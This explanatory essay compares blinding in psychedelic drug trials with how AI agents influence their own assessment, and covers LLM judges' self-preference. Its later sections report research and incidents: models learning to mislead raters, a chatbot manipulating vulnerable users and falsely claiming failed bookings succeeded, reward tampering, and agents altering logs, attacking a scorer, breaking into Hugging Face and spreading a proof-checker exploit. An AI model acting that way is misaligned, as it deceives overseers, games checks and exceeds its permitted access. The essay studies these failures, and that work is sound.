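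The earlier draft, FDA's *Psychedelic Drugs* (2023), advised hiding both the treatment and the visit number from raters, because a rater who knows that an interview took place after the dose may expect to see improvement. The draft also said that a therapist who watches the session can usually tell what the patient took, so it was preferable for someone else to provide the later psychotherapy. Using a different therapist reduces performance bias, which blinding the raters cannot do.

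None of these measures stops patients from knowing what they took. In its final guidance, the FDA therefore also asks for results that are "strongly persuasive and robust across study endpoints". The law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA’s New Psychedelic Drug Guidance Paves a Path to Approval* (2026) that the draft did not contain that phrase. The demand makes sense if expectation can produce a modest benefit but not a large one. No one knows how large a benefit expectation can produce in people who are certain they took a psychedelic.

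The US government also wants faster decisions. An executive order of April 2026 made psychedelic approvals a national priority, and the FDA gave priority vouchers to psilocybin for depression and methylone for post-traumatic stress disorder (Psychiatric Times, 2026). In July, Clinical Trials Arena reported that Compass Pathways expected to finish submitting its psilocybin application by the end of the year. In November, Compass and another developer, Usona, were still competing for the first approval (Parrish, 2026, *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*).

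Other researchers accept that patients will know which treatment they are getting, and look for a fairer comparison. *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (Williams, Barnett and Szigeti, 2026) compared improvement in eight psychedelic trials (249 patients) with improvement in 16 trials where patients knew they were taking an ordinary antidepressant (7,921 patients). Patients on antidepressants improved by an average of only 0.3 points more on a standard depression scale (95% confidence interval from 1.98 points more to 1.39 points less).

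That result is a useful check on the large benefits reported for psychedelics, but nobody randomly assigned patients to one kind of trial or the other. Patients who volunteer for psilocybin may be harder to treat, for example. Williams and colleagues also found that antidepressants did 1.3 points better when patients knew what they were taking, with no such difference for psychedelics. They took this to confirm that psychedelic trials are never really blind. But their interval for psychedelics ran from −3.08 to 1.73, so they could easily have missed a difference as large as the one for antidepressants.

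### Active placebos

An active placebo imitates the side effects of a drug without treating the illness. In some older trials of antidepressants, the placebo contained atropine, which causes a dry mouth. If patients in both groups have a dry mouth, they can no longer use it to work out which pill they got.

A 2004 Cochrane review pooled nine trials, with 751 participants, that compared antidepressants with active placebos. Antidepressants did 0.39 standard deviations better, but only 0.17 better (0.00 to 0.34) when the reviewers left out one unusually positive trial. Trials with ordinary placebos typically find a benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations, so whether active placebos appear to shrink the benefit depends on that one trial.

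A more direct test is to compare active and ordinary placebos within the same trial. A 2023 Cochrane review of trials that used both found that patients' own reports were 0.08 standard deviations better with the active placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.20 better to 0.04 worse. That interval includes no difference, but it also includes a difference of 0.20, which would be two thirds of the usual benefit of an antidepressant. The evidence is therefore too imprecise to show whether active placebos change estimated effects by an amount that matters.

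An active placebo can help only if people mistake it for the drug, and niacin rarely passes for a psychedelic. Participants in the depression trial almost never mistook it for psilocybin, and in another psilocybin trial that used a low dose of niacin, staff guessed correctly in 28 of 29 cases, according to *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths*. Few researchers try active placebos. *Registered Clinical Trials of Ayahuasca and DMT* found them in only 3.8% of registered trials of those two drugs.

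A small dose of the psychedelic itself may better hide which treatment a participant received. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, participants received a placebo, 10 micrograms of LSD and 20 micrograms of LSD in separate sessions. At the end of each session, they identified the 20-microgram dose 61% of the time and the 10-microgram dose 38% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. But a dose too small to notice is easy to tell apart from a noticeable one. In a psilocybin trial that compared a high dose with a low one, staff rated the dose at 7.0 out of 10 in the high-dose group and 1.7 in the low-dose group.

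Researchers can also make participants less sure what to look for. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose*, healthy volunteers were told that they might get a placebo or any of five drugs, including ibuprofen and a sedative, but they got either psilocybin or a placebo. Someone who felt slightly odd could then attribute the feeling to the sedative. The method is less likely to work at full doses, because participants who hallucinate can rule out drugs such as ibuprofen. It also requires researchers to mislead participants, which makes consent harder to justify.

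### Bang's index

To measure blinding, investigators usually ask people which treatment they think a patient received and let them answer "don't know". The percentage of correct guesses is hard to interpret alone, because guessers will often be right by luck. Bang's index subtracts the incorrect guesses and divides by everyone asked, including those who answered "don't know":

Bang's index = (correct − incorrect) ÷ everyone asked

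If 60 of 100 patients guess correctly, 20 guess incorrectly and 20 don't know, the index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. This is the result to expect if 40 patients knew their treatment, 20 said they didn't know and the other 40 guessed at random. An index of 1 means everyone was right, 0 means there were as many correct guesses as incorrect ones, and a negative index means more people were wrong than right.

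Investigators calculate the index separately for each group. In the psilocybin and niacin trial, the index based on participants' answers after a year was about 0.9 for psilocybin and 1 for niacin.

Researchers often read too much into an index near 0 from a small study. *Enhancing the response inhibition skill of soccer players with repeated tDCS* tested weak electrical stimulation of the brain. Of the 12 players who received it, 5 guessed correctly, 4 guessed incorrectly and 3 were unsure, which gives an index of 0.08. Because the confidence interval included 0, the paper concluded that blinding had worked. But the interval ran from −0.40 to 0.57, so the result also fits half the players knowing they had received the stimulation.

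### The James index

The older James index gives one figure for the whole trial, and its scale runs in the opposite direction. The index is 0 when everyone guesses correctly, about 0.5 when everyone guesses at random, and 1 when everyone answers "don't know".

Let *d* be the share of people who answer "don't know". Among the rest, let *w* be the share who guess wrongly, and let *e* be the share who would guess wrongly if their guesses had nothing to do with the treatment. Then:

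James index = [1 + *d* + (1 − *d*) × (*w* − *e*) ÷ *e*] ÷ 2

Suppose a trial has two groups of 100, each with 60 correct guesses, 20 incorrect guesses and 20 "don't know" answers, so *d* is 0.2. Of the 160 people who guessed, 40 were wrong, so *w* is 0.25. Each treatment got half of the guesses, so *e* is 0.5. The index is [1 + 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.5)] ÷ 2 = 0.4, which is below 0.5 and suggests that some people knew which treatment was given.

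The two indices can lead to different conclusions because they treat groups and "don't know" answers differently:

| Correct, incorrect and "don't know" answers per 100 people | Bang, drug group | Bang, placebo group | James, whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20 and 20 in both groups | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60, 20 and 20 on the drug; 20, 60 and 20 on placebo | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20, 0 and 80 in both groups | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

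In the second row, most people in both groups think they got the drug. Their guesses carry no information about which treatment they received, and the James index correctly suggests that blinding held. Someone who saw only Bang's index for the drug group would think that many patients knew they had received the drug. The two Bang figures together show that both groups mostly guessed the drug, which the James index alone cannot show.

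In the third row, all forty people who guessed were right, which is strong evidence of a leak. The James index is still high because it counts "don't know" as a sign of good blinding. Some people who gave that answer may have had a suspicion they preferred not to mention.

The choice of index can change how well blinded a trial appears. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, 18 of the 41 patients on the drug guessed their treatment correctly, 15 guessed placebo and 8 were unsure. Of the 39 on placebo, 26 guessed correctly, 8 guessed the drug and 5 were unsure. Bang's index is 0.07 for the drug group and 0.46 for the placebo group. The James index, which covers both groups together, is 0.45, close to its value for random guessing.

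The investigators used neither index. They tested whether more than half of each group had guessed correctly, and found only borderline evidence of this in the placebo group (P = 0.053). Their test counted unsure patients as wrong guesses. Of the 34 placebo patients who did guess, 26 were right and 8 were wrong, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

### What a correct guess shows

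The main objection to these tests is that a correct guess can have two very different causes. Suppose that a trial ends with the following result, in which everyone who improved guessed that they had taken the drug and everyone else guessed placebo:

| | Improved, guessed drug | Did not improve, guessed placebo |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients on the drug | 60 | 40 |
| 100 patients on placebo | 30 | 70 |

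In all, 65% of patients guessed correctly. One explanation is that the drug works, the blinding was perfect, and patients based their guesses on whether they felt better. Another is that the drug only causes a dry mouth. In that case, 60 patients on the drug and 30 on placebo had a dry mouth, concluded that they were taking the drug, and reported feeling better because they believed it. Both explanations produce the same table, so any index calculated from it is also the same. An investigator who adjusted the result for patients' guesses would remove a real benefit in the first case and a false one in the second.

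Asking patients why they guessed as they did helps a little. In the pramipexole trial, 20 of the 26 placebo patients who guessed correctly said that they had not improved, and 8 of those 20 also mentioned few or no side effects. Among the 18 patients who correctly guessed the drug, 11 mentioned improvement. Much of the apparent unblinding may therefore reflect whether patients felt their depression had improved. But people don't always know why they believe something, and a patient who noticed a side effect may have started to feel better because of it.

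A reanalysis of an influential trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine in adolescents had the same difficulty. *Treatment guesses in the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study* (Jureidini, Moncrieff and colleagues, 2023) found that patients' guesses about which pill they were taking were related to their improvement, while the pill they actually took made little difference after accounting for the guess. Believing they were taking fluoxetine may have helped patients improve, but improving may instead have led them to guess fluoxetine. Of the 221 adolescents, 151 had their guesses recorded at week 6, when many could already tell whether they were improving.

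### Whether trials should test blinding

Because of this ambiguity, the CONSORT guideline no longer asks authors who tested blinding to report how they did so. The 2001 version included this request, but the 2010 version dropped it and the 2025 version did not restore it. The 2025 commentary explains that patients and staff often know the outcome by the end of a trial, so their guesses may reflect whether they think the treatment worked. It still encourages investigators who test blinding to report the full results and their limitations.

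CONSORT's commentary still recommends that authors report known failures of blinding, procedures for emergency unblinding, and the risk that people could have worked out the treatment. In a random sample of 300 reports of blinded trials, only 8% discussed that risk.

Critics of testing also point out that an assessor's beliefs can bias scores even if they are unrelated to the treatment patients received. An assessor who wrongly thinks certain patients got the drug may score them too generously. If such mistakes are equally common in both groups, they add error to the trial without favouring the drug. Guesses may therefore have affected the scores even if a test finds that they were no better than chance.

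Vanderijst, Faillie and colleagues (2026) argue that psychedelic research faces a double standard. Participants in other trials often guess their treatment correctly too, but researchers rarely check, and regulators generally don't treat it as an obstacle to approval. They are right that a field shouldn't look worse just because it tests its blinding. But the degree of unblinding differs greatly. The index was 0.07 among people taking pramipexole, so most of them could have been unsure what they were taking, but about 0.9 among people taking psilocybin, so very few of them could have been.

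The ambiguity is also much smaller for psychedelics, because a correct guess is more informative when people make it before the treatment could have helped. In the LSD study, participants recognised the 20-microgram dose at the end of a single session, and the experiment was on visual perception, so they had no recovery to notice. This helps to explain why the FDA recommends blinding questionnaires for psychedelic trials, although CONSORT does not ask for them in general.

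Investigators can therefore ask patients to guess which treatment they are getting soon after the first dose, and again at the end. If many are right from the start, the taste or side effects are probably revealing the treatment. The CONSORT commentary also recommends checking for this before the trial begins, while the placebo can still be changed. Healthy volunteers could try the drug and the placebo, for instance, and say whether they can tell them apart. This test would miss side effects that take weeks to appear, and it would not show what patients might later tell the assessor.

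## How AI agents have influenced their own assessment

A drug can give itself away to an assessor through its taste or side effects, but it can't argue with the assessor or edit the trial's records. AI agents have persuaded their assessors, and some have altered the logs of their own work. The documented cases differ in which part of the assessment the agent affected, and each has a rough counterpart in a clinical trial:

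| What the agent affects | Counterpart in a trial |
|---|---|
| The assessor's judgment | A patient charms the doctor into recording a better result |
| The evidence the assessor sees | Staff fail to send some heart attacks to the committee |
| The data used to build an automated assessor | A manufacturer picks the example wounds on which assessors practise |
| The record or the scoring code | Someone changes entries in the trial's database |

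An agent can influence its assessment deliberately, by working out how it will be assessed and acting on that. It may also learn to mislead its raters without planning to, because training strengthens any behaviour that earned a high score.

### Persuading the assessor

Developers train many chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

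In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a language model's wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a language model (a program that generates text) chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes per answer. In the second, a model wrote a short computer program, and 10 students who knew how to program had ten minutes to evaluate it and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

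| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Arguments that evaluators of this task would probably accept | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Answers that chatbot users in general would probably prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

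Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the share of their work that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Hiding which model wrote an answer could not prevent this, because evaluators were persuaded by the answers themselves. After training, the models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the few tests evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues could detect this only because they already had the right answers. A developer who spot-checks a model's work without knowing the right answers may be misled in the same way.

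In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found a serious weakness in the experiments with passages. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could reward little except a convincing argument.

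Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models. They gave both programs the whole passage, used a newer language model and made the setup more realistic in other ways. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The shortened passages therefore don't explain the whole difference. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators and looked only briefly at the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

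In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and co-authors said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters lack the time to check long documents. They added that training software often shortens texts. Chandna and colleagues object that the 2024 paper mentions neither choice. The experiments with passages are therefore good evidence of what training can do when the assessor cannot check an answer, but not of how often ordinary training meets that condition. In a check that fits this reading, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, and the models improved and misled evaluators far less often.

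### Targeting the raters who can be swayed

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human opinion can reward an AI for misleading people. Carroll had earlier helped show that this can happen with ratings from a chatbot's own users. Companies have reasons to train on such ratings, which cost nothing to collect and reflect what keeps customers happy.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot in repeated rounds of conversation with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated it with a thumbs up or down. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the conversations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and violence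 among users who rewarded it for doing so.

At first, every simulated user could be swayed in this way. The researchers then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from information about their character, and it gave everyone else sound advice. It had to tell the two groups apart to get the highest total rating, because most users rated good advice highest.

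This makes the influence hard to find. When only 2% of the users in training were easy to sway, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

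The experiment shows that an average over all raters can hide serious harm to a few. It doesn't show how often chatbots manipulate real people, because the users were artificial and the researchers had written the instructions that made some of them easy to sway. The researchers also admit that one of their settings, in which users who took a risk always had a good experience, was unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are better protected than users. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. When a user is the assessor, the chatbot can learn that person's weaknesses from the conversation. Keeping the agent from knowing its assessor is a kind of blinding that drug trials don't need.

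### Hiding evidence from the assessor

In the travel bookings, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error, but users saw only what the chatbot told them. They tended to give poor ratings when it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it carried on as though it had never tried to book, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea.

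These users had the same problem as the adjudication committees that never hear about some heart attacks. Even a fair user would have given a high rating to a booking that didn't exist. The researchers found the false reports because they could see the tool's responses.

They then tried to prevent this by using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming false successes, but it still had an incentive to avoid bad ratings, and it learned to talk users out of booking instead. That is harder to recognise as misconduct, because a good travel agent might also ask whether a customer really wants to fly into a storm.

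### Skewing the data behind an automated assessor

An agent can also influence the reward model that will assess it during training. Developers usually build a reward model by showing raters several answers from the chatbot they are about to train and asking which is better, so the reward model learns from the chatbot's own answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how an unwanted habit can get into the reward model this way even if no rater likes the habit.

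The weakness is that a rater's choice shows which answer is better but not why. A standard reward model gives each answer a score and predicts raters' choices from the difference between two scores:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a chatbot's good answers always mention a certain brand and its poor answers never do, and the reward model can give points for both quality and the brand. If it gives 2 points for quality and none for the brand, a good answer scores 2 points more than a poor one, and the formula predicts that raters will choose it 88% of the time. The prediction is the same if the model gives 1 point for each, or none for quality and 2 for the brand. More comparisons of the same kind won't distinguish these three versions, because all three fit them equally well. The same confounding affects comparisons between blinded and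 non-blinded trials.

To test this, Hahm and colleagues trained a small language model to have such a habit. It learned to answer requests containing the phrase "can you" in one of two ways, with equal probability. One kind of answer was helpful and kept mentioning "AI", while the other was unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it. The researchers collected four answers to each of 5,120 requests. Another language model, GPT-4.1, stood in for the raters, and the researchers paired the answer it rated highest for each request with the one it rated lowest.

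In 41% of the pairs, only the answer GPT-4.1 preferred mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human raters' choices showed much the same pattern (36% and 1%). When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one that didn't mention AI. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices gave the higher score to the answer that mentioned AI in 77% of such pairs.

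The researchers then trained the language model against this reward model, and the share of its answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%. They also tried a milder procedure without further training, in which the model writes up to 16 answers and the reward model picks the best. This had the same kind of effect, and its size depended on how much better the answers with the habit were:

| Quality of answers that mention AI, compared with the rest | Share mentioning AI, single answer | Share mentioning AI, best of 16 |
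|---|---|---|
| Much better | 20% | 60% |
| Slightly better | 11% | 33% |
| About the same | | No increase |
| Much better, without a trigger phrase | 45% | 97% |

The same procedure strengthened nine other habits, including sexist claims, praise for Tesla or Coca-Cola and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

Using independent assessors did not solve the problem. The researchers had four reward models from other developers pick the best answers. All four scored answers without the word "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar, yet the share of answers that mentioned AI still rose. The models correctly picked the better answers, which happened to be the ones that mentioned AI. Blinding would not help here either, because the models had no bias toward mentions of AI that hiding information could remove.

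The reward model can also transfer the habit to other models. When the researchers used the skewed comparisons to train two ordinary language models without the habit, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a separate test, adding such comparisons to an ordinary data set strengthened the habit once they made up 5% of the total.

Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features also reduced the habit, keeping the share at or below 67%, but the language model's answers then improved much less. Rebuilding the reward model with fresh comparisons largely suppressed the habit by the fifth round, though the answers again improved more slowly. The researchers' method for detecting the problem raised too many false alarms to be practical.

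Nobody knows whether the problem arises in ordinary training. Hahm and colleagues planted the habit, and made the answers without it so poor that raters had little choice. Their result when answers with the habit were only slightly better is more worrying, because small links between quality and an unrelated habit are probably common.

### Tampering with the score

In an early, artificial experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery and then more serious misconduct. Some models went on to alter files that defined their reward, which showed that learning small forms of cheating can lead to larger ones. Williams and colleagues note that models altered the files only in very rare cases and after a carefully designed series of tasks. Hahm and colleagues point out that the altered files played no part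 in the actual training, so the models gained nothing from changing them.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found a similar progression in training environments that a developer had used for real products. Once models had learned to get high scores without doing the task, they also became more deceptive and more willing to misbehave in tests unrelated to the original tasks.

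In July 2026, agents tried to defeat a scoring system on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from the software under attack. The test's designers had not realised that some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Many agents given these tasks started looking for another way to pass.

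METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had set up a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files within days. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without attacking the software.

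Having read a paper about the test, the agents expected the scorer to check the log of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the data improperly. So instead of simply submitting the data, they looked for ways to swap the software under test for an easier target, alter their logs and interfere with the scorer. OpenAI had not set up the log check, so submitting the data would have worked. METR examined roughly 1,300 logs and found alterations in about 7%. All the alterations it saw were small tests, though it might have missed better-hidden ones. By 13 July, when the period METR studied ended, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer.

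About 700 of the agents also took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) puts more weight on the agents' search for models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. Both motives probably played a part, but METR's explanation better fits the agents with impossible tasks. Many of them had already concluded that their task had no solution, so an answer key would have been little use to them.

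According to OpenAI, agents also put their own version of the test software into a shared store under a trusted name, but OpenAI found no sign that any test had run it. Other agents gained wide access to OpenAI's research systems on 19 July and may have exposed a limited part of them to internet traffic.

Security alerts were slow to expose the agents. An alert on 27 June led staff to an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Another alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI connected that alert to the break-in the next day.

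METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for this analysis. METR describes the agents as often unreliable.

The incident was unusually large, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

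### Cheating that spreads between agents

When many agents work together, one agent's exploit of the scorer can change how the others behave. In an experiment with 100 Google DeepMind agents trying to prove mathematical statements, one agent found that the automatic checker would accept false proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) describes how the exploit spread through a shared library, where the system saved every accepted proof and other agents looked for useful techniques. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems with valid proofs, and the checker then accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 within 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by warning others, filing complaints or suggesting better checks, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

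In the OpenAI incident, more than 90% of the agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents on the board may therefore have been unusually willing to join in, so the high rate isn't clear evidence that the behavior spread from one agent to another.

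An experiment could separate these explanations by controlling what each agent sees of the others' work. The DeepMind case shows that when an assessor wrongly accepts one piece of work, many more errors can follow. Catching the cheat afterwards may not help much if other agents have already seen how it was done.

### Telling deliberate influence from selection

Selection alone can explain the results of the experiments on human raters and on comparison data. The models that Wen and colleagues trained had no contact with the human evaluators, and Hahm and colleagues' model needed no information about its training. In both cases, training or repeated sampling favoured answers that did well with an assessor who could not tell what made them good.

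The targeted chatbot is harder to classify. When Williams and colleagues asked a version of it to write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate users, supposedly for their own good, which makes the manipulation sound deliberate. But training had already rewarded the manipulation, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. The chatbot may have learned the behaviour first and then produced reasons to fit it.

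Evidence of deliberate influence is stronger when an agent states that it knows what its users want but does otherwise. METR's progress report for June to August 2025 describes cases in which models cheated even though their written reasoning showed awareness that users would not want them to.

The altered logs in the OpenAI incident are even better evidence, because they don't depend only on what the agents wrote. The scorer in this test never read the logs, so altering them could not raise an agent's score. Rewards from this scorer therefore cannot explain the behaviour. It can be explained by the agents' mistaken belief about how they would be assessed, which they kept acting on.

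Selection may still have produced the tendency to form such theories. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of that training took place while agents were already using an unauthorised message board. Such training can strengthen a general habit of investigating the assessor, which an agent then applies to scorers it has never encountered. If a developer fixes one faulty scorer, the agent can no longer gain from that fault, but it keeps the habit.

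## Hiding the author from the judge and the test from the agent

When one language model grades another's work, developers can blind the judge by leaving out the author's name, so that it doesn't bias the grade. They can also try to keep an agent from realising that its current task is a test, so that this knowledge doesn't change how it behaves. Blinding patients in a trial serves a similar purpose.

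### Judges that favour their own work

A judge is usually an ordinary language model that is given a task, one or more answers and instructions for grading. It may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or decide whether an answer meets each item on a checklist. Developers use the verdicts to rank models and as rewards in training. The prompt often leaves out who wrote each answer, but the judge may be the same model that wrote one of them, and it may favour that answer more than its quality deserves. Researchers call this self-preference.

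In an influential early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles. When two models compare their summaries with each other's and agree about quality, the shares of wins they give themselves should add up to 100%. The shares added up to more, a sign of self-preference. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained models in ways that changed how well they recognised their own writing, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. This suggested that judges favour some answers because they recognise them. If so, hiding the author from the judge should help.

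But a judge can also favour its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. A model that cannot answer a question may have this problem, and will then sometimes pick its own answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by taking cases where the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and replacing the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. On questions about long passages, the judge Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time and other models' wrong answers 28.8% of the time. Only the difference of 6.5 percentage points can be self-preference.

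Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. GPT-5, a newer model, classified the summaries as inferior, so this result depends on its judgment. Some judges still showed substantial self-preference. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 23 points more often than other models' wrong answers, though only 58 questions were suitable for this comparison.

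Self-preference can appear even when a computer can check every criterion. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked language models to judge whether programs would pass certain tests and whether answers obeyed rules such as "no commas". They measured how often each judge passed work that had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own work by the rate for unrelated models' work. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For programs, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5 and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It therefore passed few faulty programs, but those were disproportionately its own. For the simple rules, most ratios were close to 1.

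GPT-5 could have made these mistakes without recognising its own programs. If it misunderstood a problem when writing a program, it may misunderstand the problem in the same way when judging that program. Pombal and colleagues say that the bias persists when they adjust for the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the judge, but this adjustment might not remove the effect of a misunderstanding peculiar to one model. The remedy would be to use a different judge, because hiding the author would not correct the misunderstanding. In their tests with simple rules, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

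### What a name does to the score

Labels are a cleaner test of observer bias, because researchers can change the name on a piece of work without changing the work. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each write ten short blog posts and then vote for the best post on each topic. The table shows the share of votes each model gave its own posts. An even split would be 33%.

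| Judge | No names | True names | False name on the judge's own posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% (as "Gemini") |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 18% (as "Gemini") |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% (as "Claude") |

Much of this seems to reflect reputation rather than self-preference. Gemini voted for its own posts less often when they were labeled with its own name and more often when they were labeled with Claude's. The doctors who trusted a drip over a tablet in the retinitis trials may have made a similar error. With only 30 posts, the exact percentages matter less than the size of the swings. Scores for separate qualities such as coherence changed much less, by at most 12 points out of 100.

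In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used labels without model names to separate authorship from reputation. They also removed differences in writing style by having each of ten models repeatedly choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Several judges gave their own selections higher scores. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher than the rest, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

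Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that gave nearly all selections similar scores. Self-preference fell to 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, although a more flexible analysis of all ten judges found no significant self-preference.

Next, they paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "another" label, while the true author made a difference of only 0.02. Most judges raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. On the most affected quality, the gap was 0.57 points, or roughly 0.36 standard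 deviations. That is larger than the average exaggeration by non-blinded assessors in clinical trials, but judging story ingredients depends far more on taste than assessing most patients does.

The effect was smaller for research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so a label doesn't simply make a judge more generous.

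Claims of authority also influence judges. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Marioriyad and others in which judges ranked work credited to an expert highest, followed by work credited to an unspecified human, a language model and an unknown author. A developer who deletes the byline should therefore also delete any mention of the author's credentials in the text, such as a claim to be a doctor.

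### What masking achieves

A judge may still recognise its own writing after the label is removed. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to prevent this by replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Each answer responded to a multiple-choice question about a long passage and included a short explanation. The table covers four of the judges, and its middle columns show how often each one picked the competitor's answer when that answer was right and the judge's own was wrong.

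| Judge | Correct verdicts, original wording | Correct verdicts, two words replaced | Recognised its own answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3%, 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0%, 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2%, 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2%, 42.8% |

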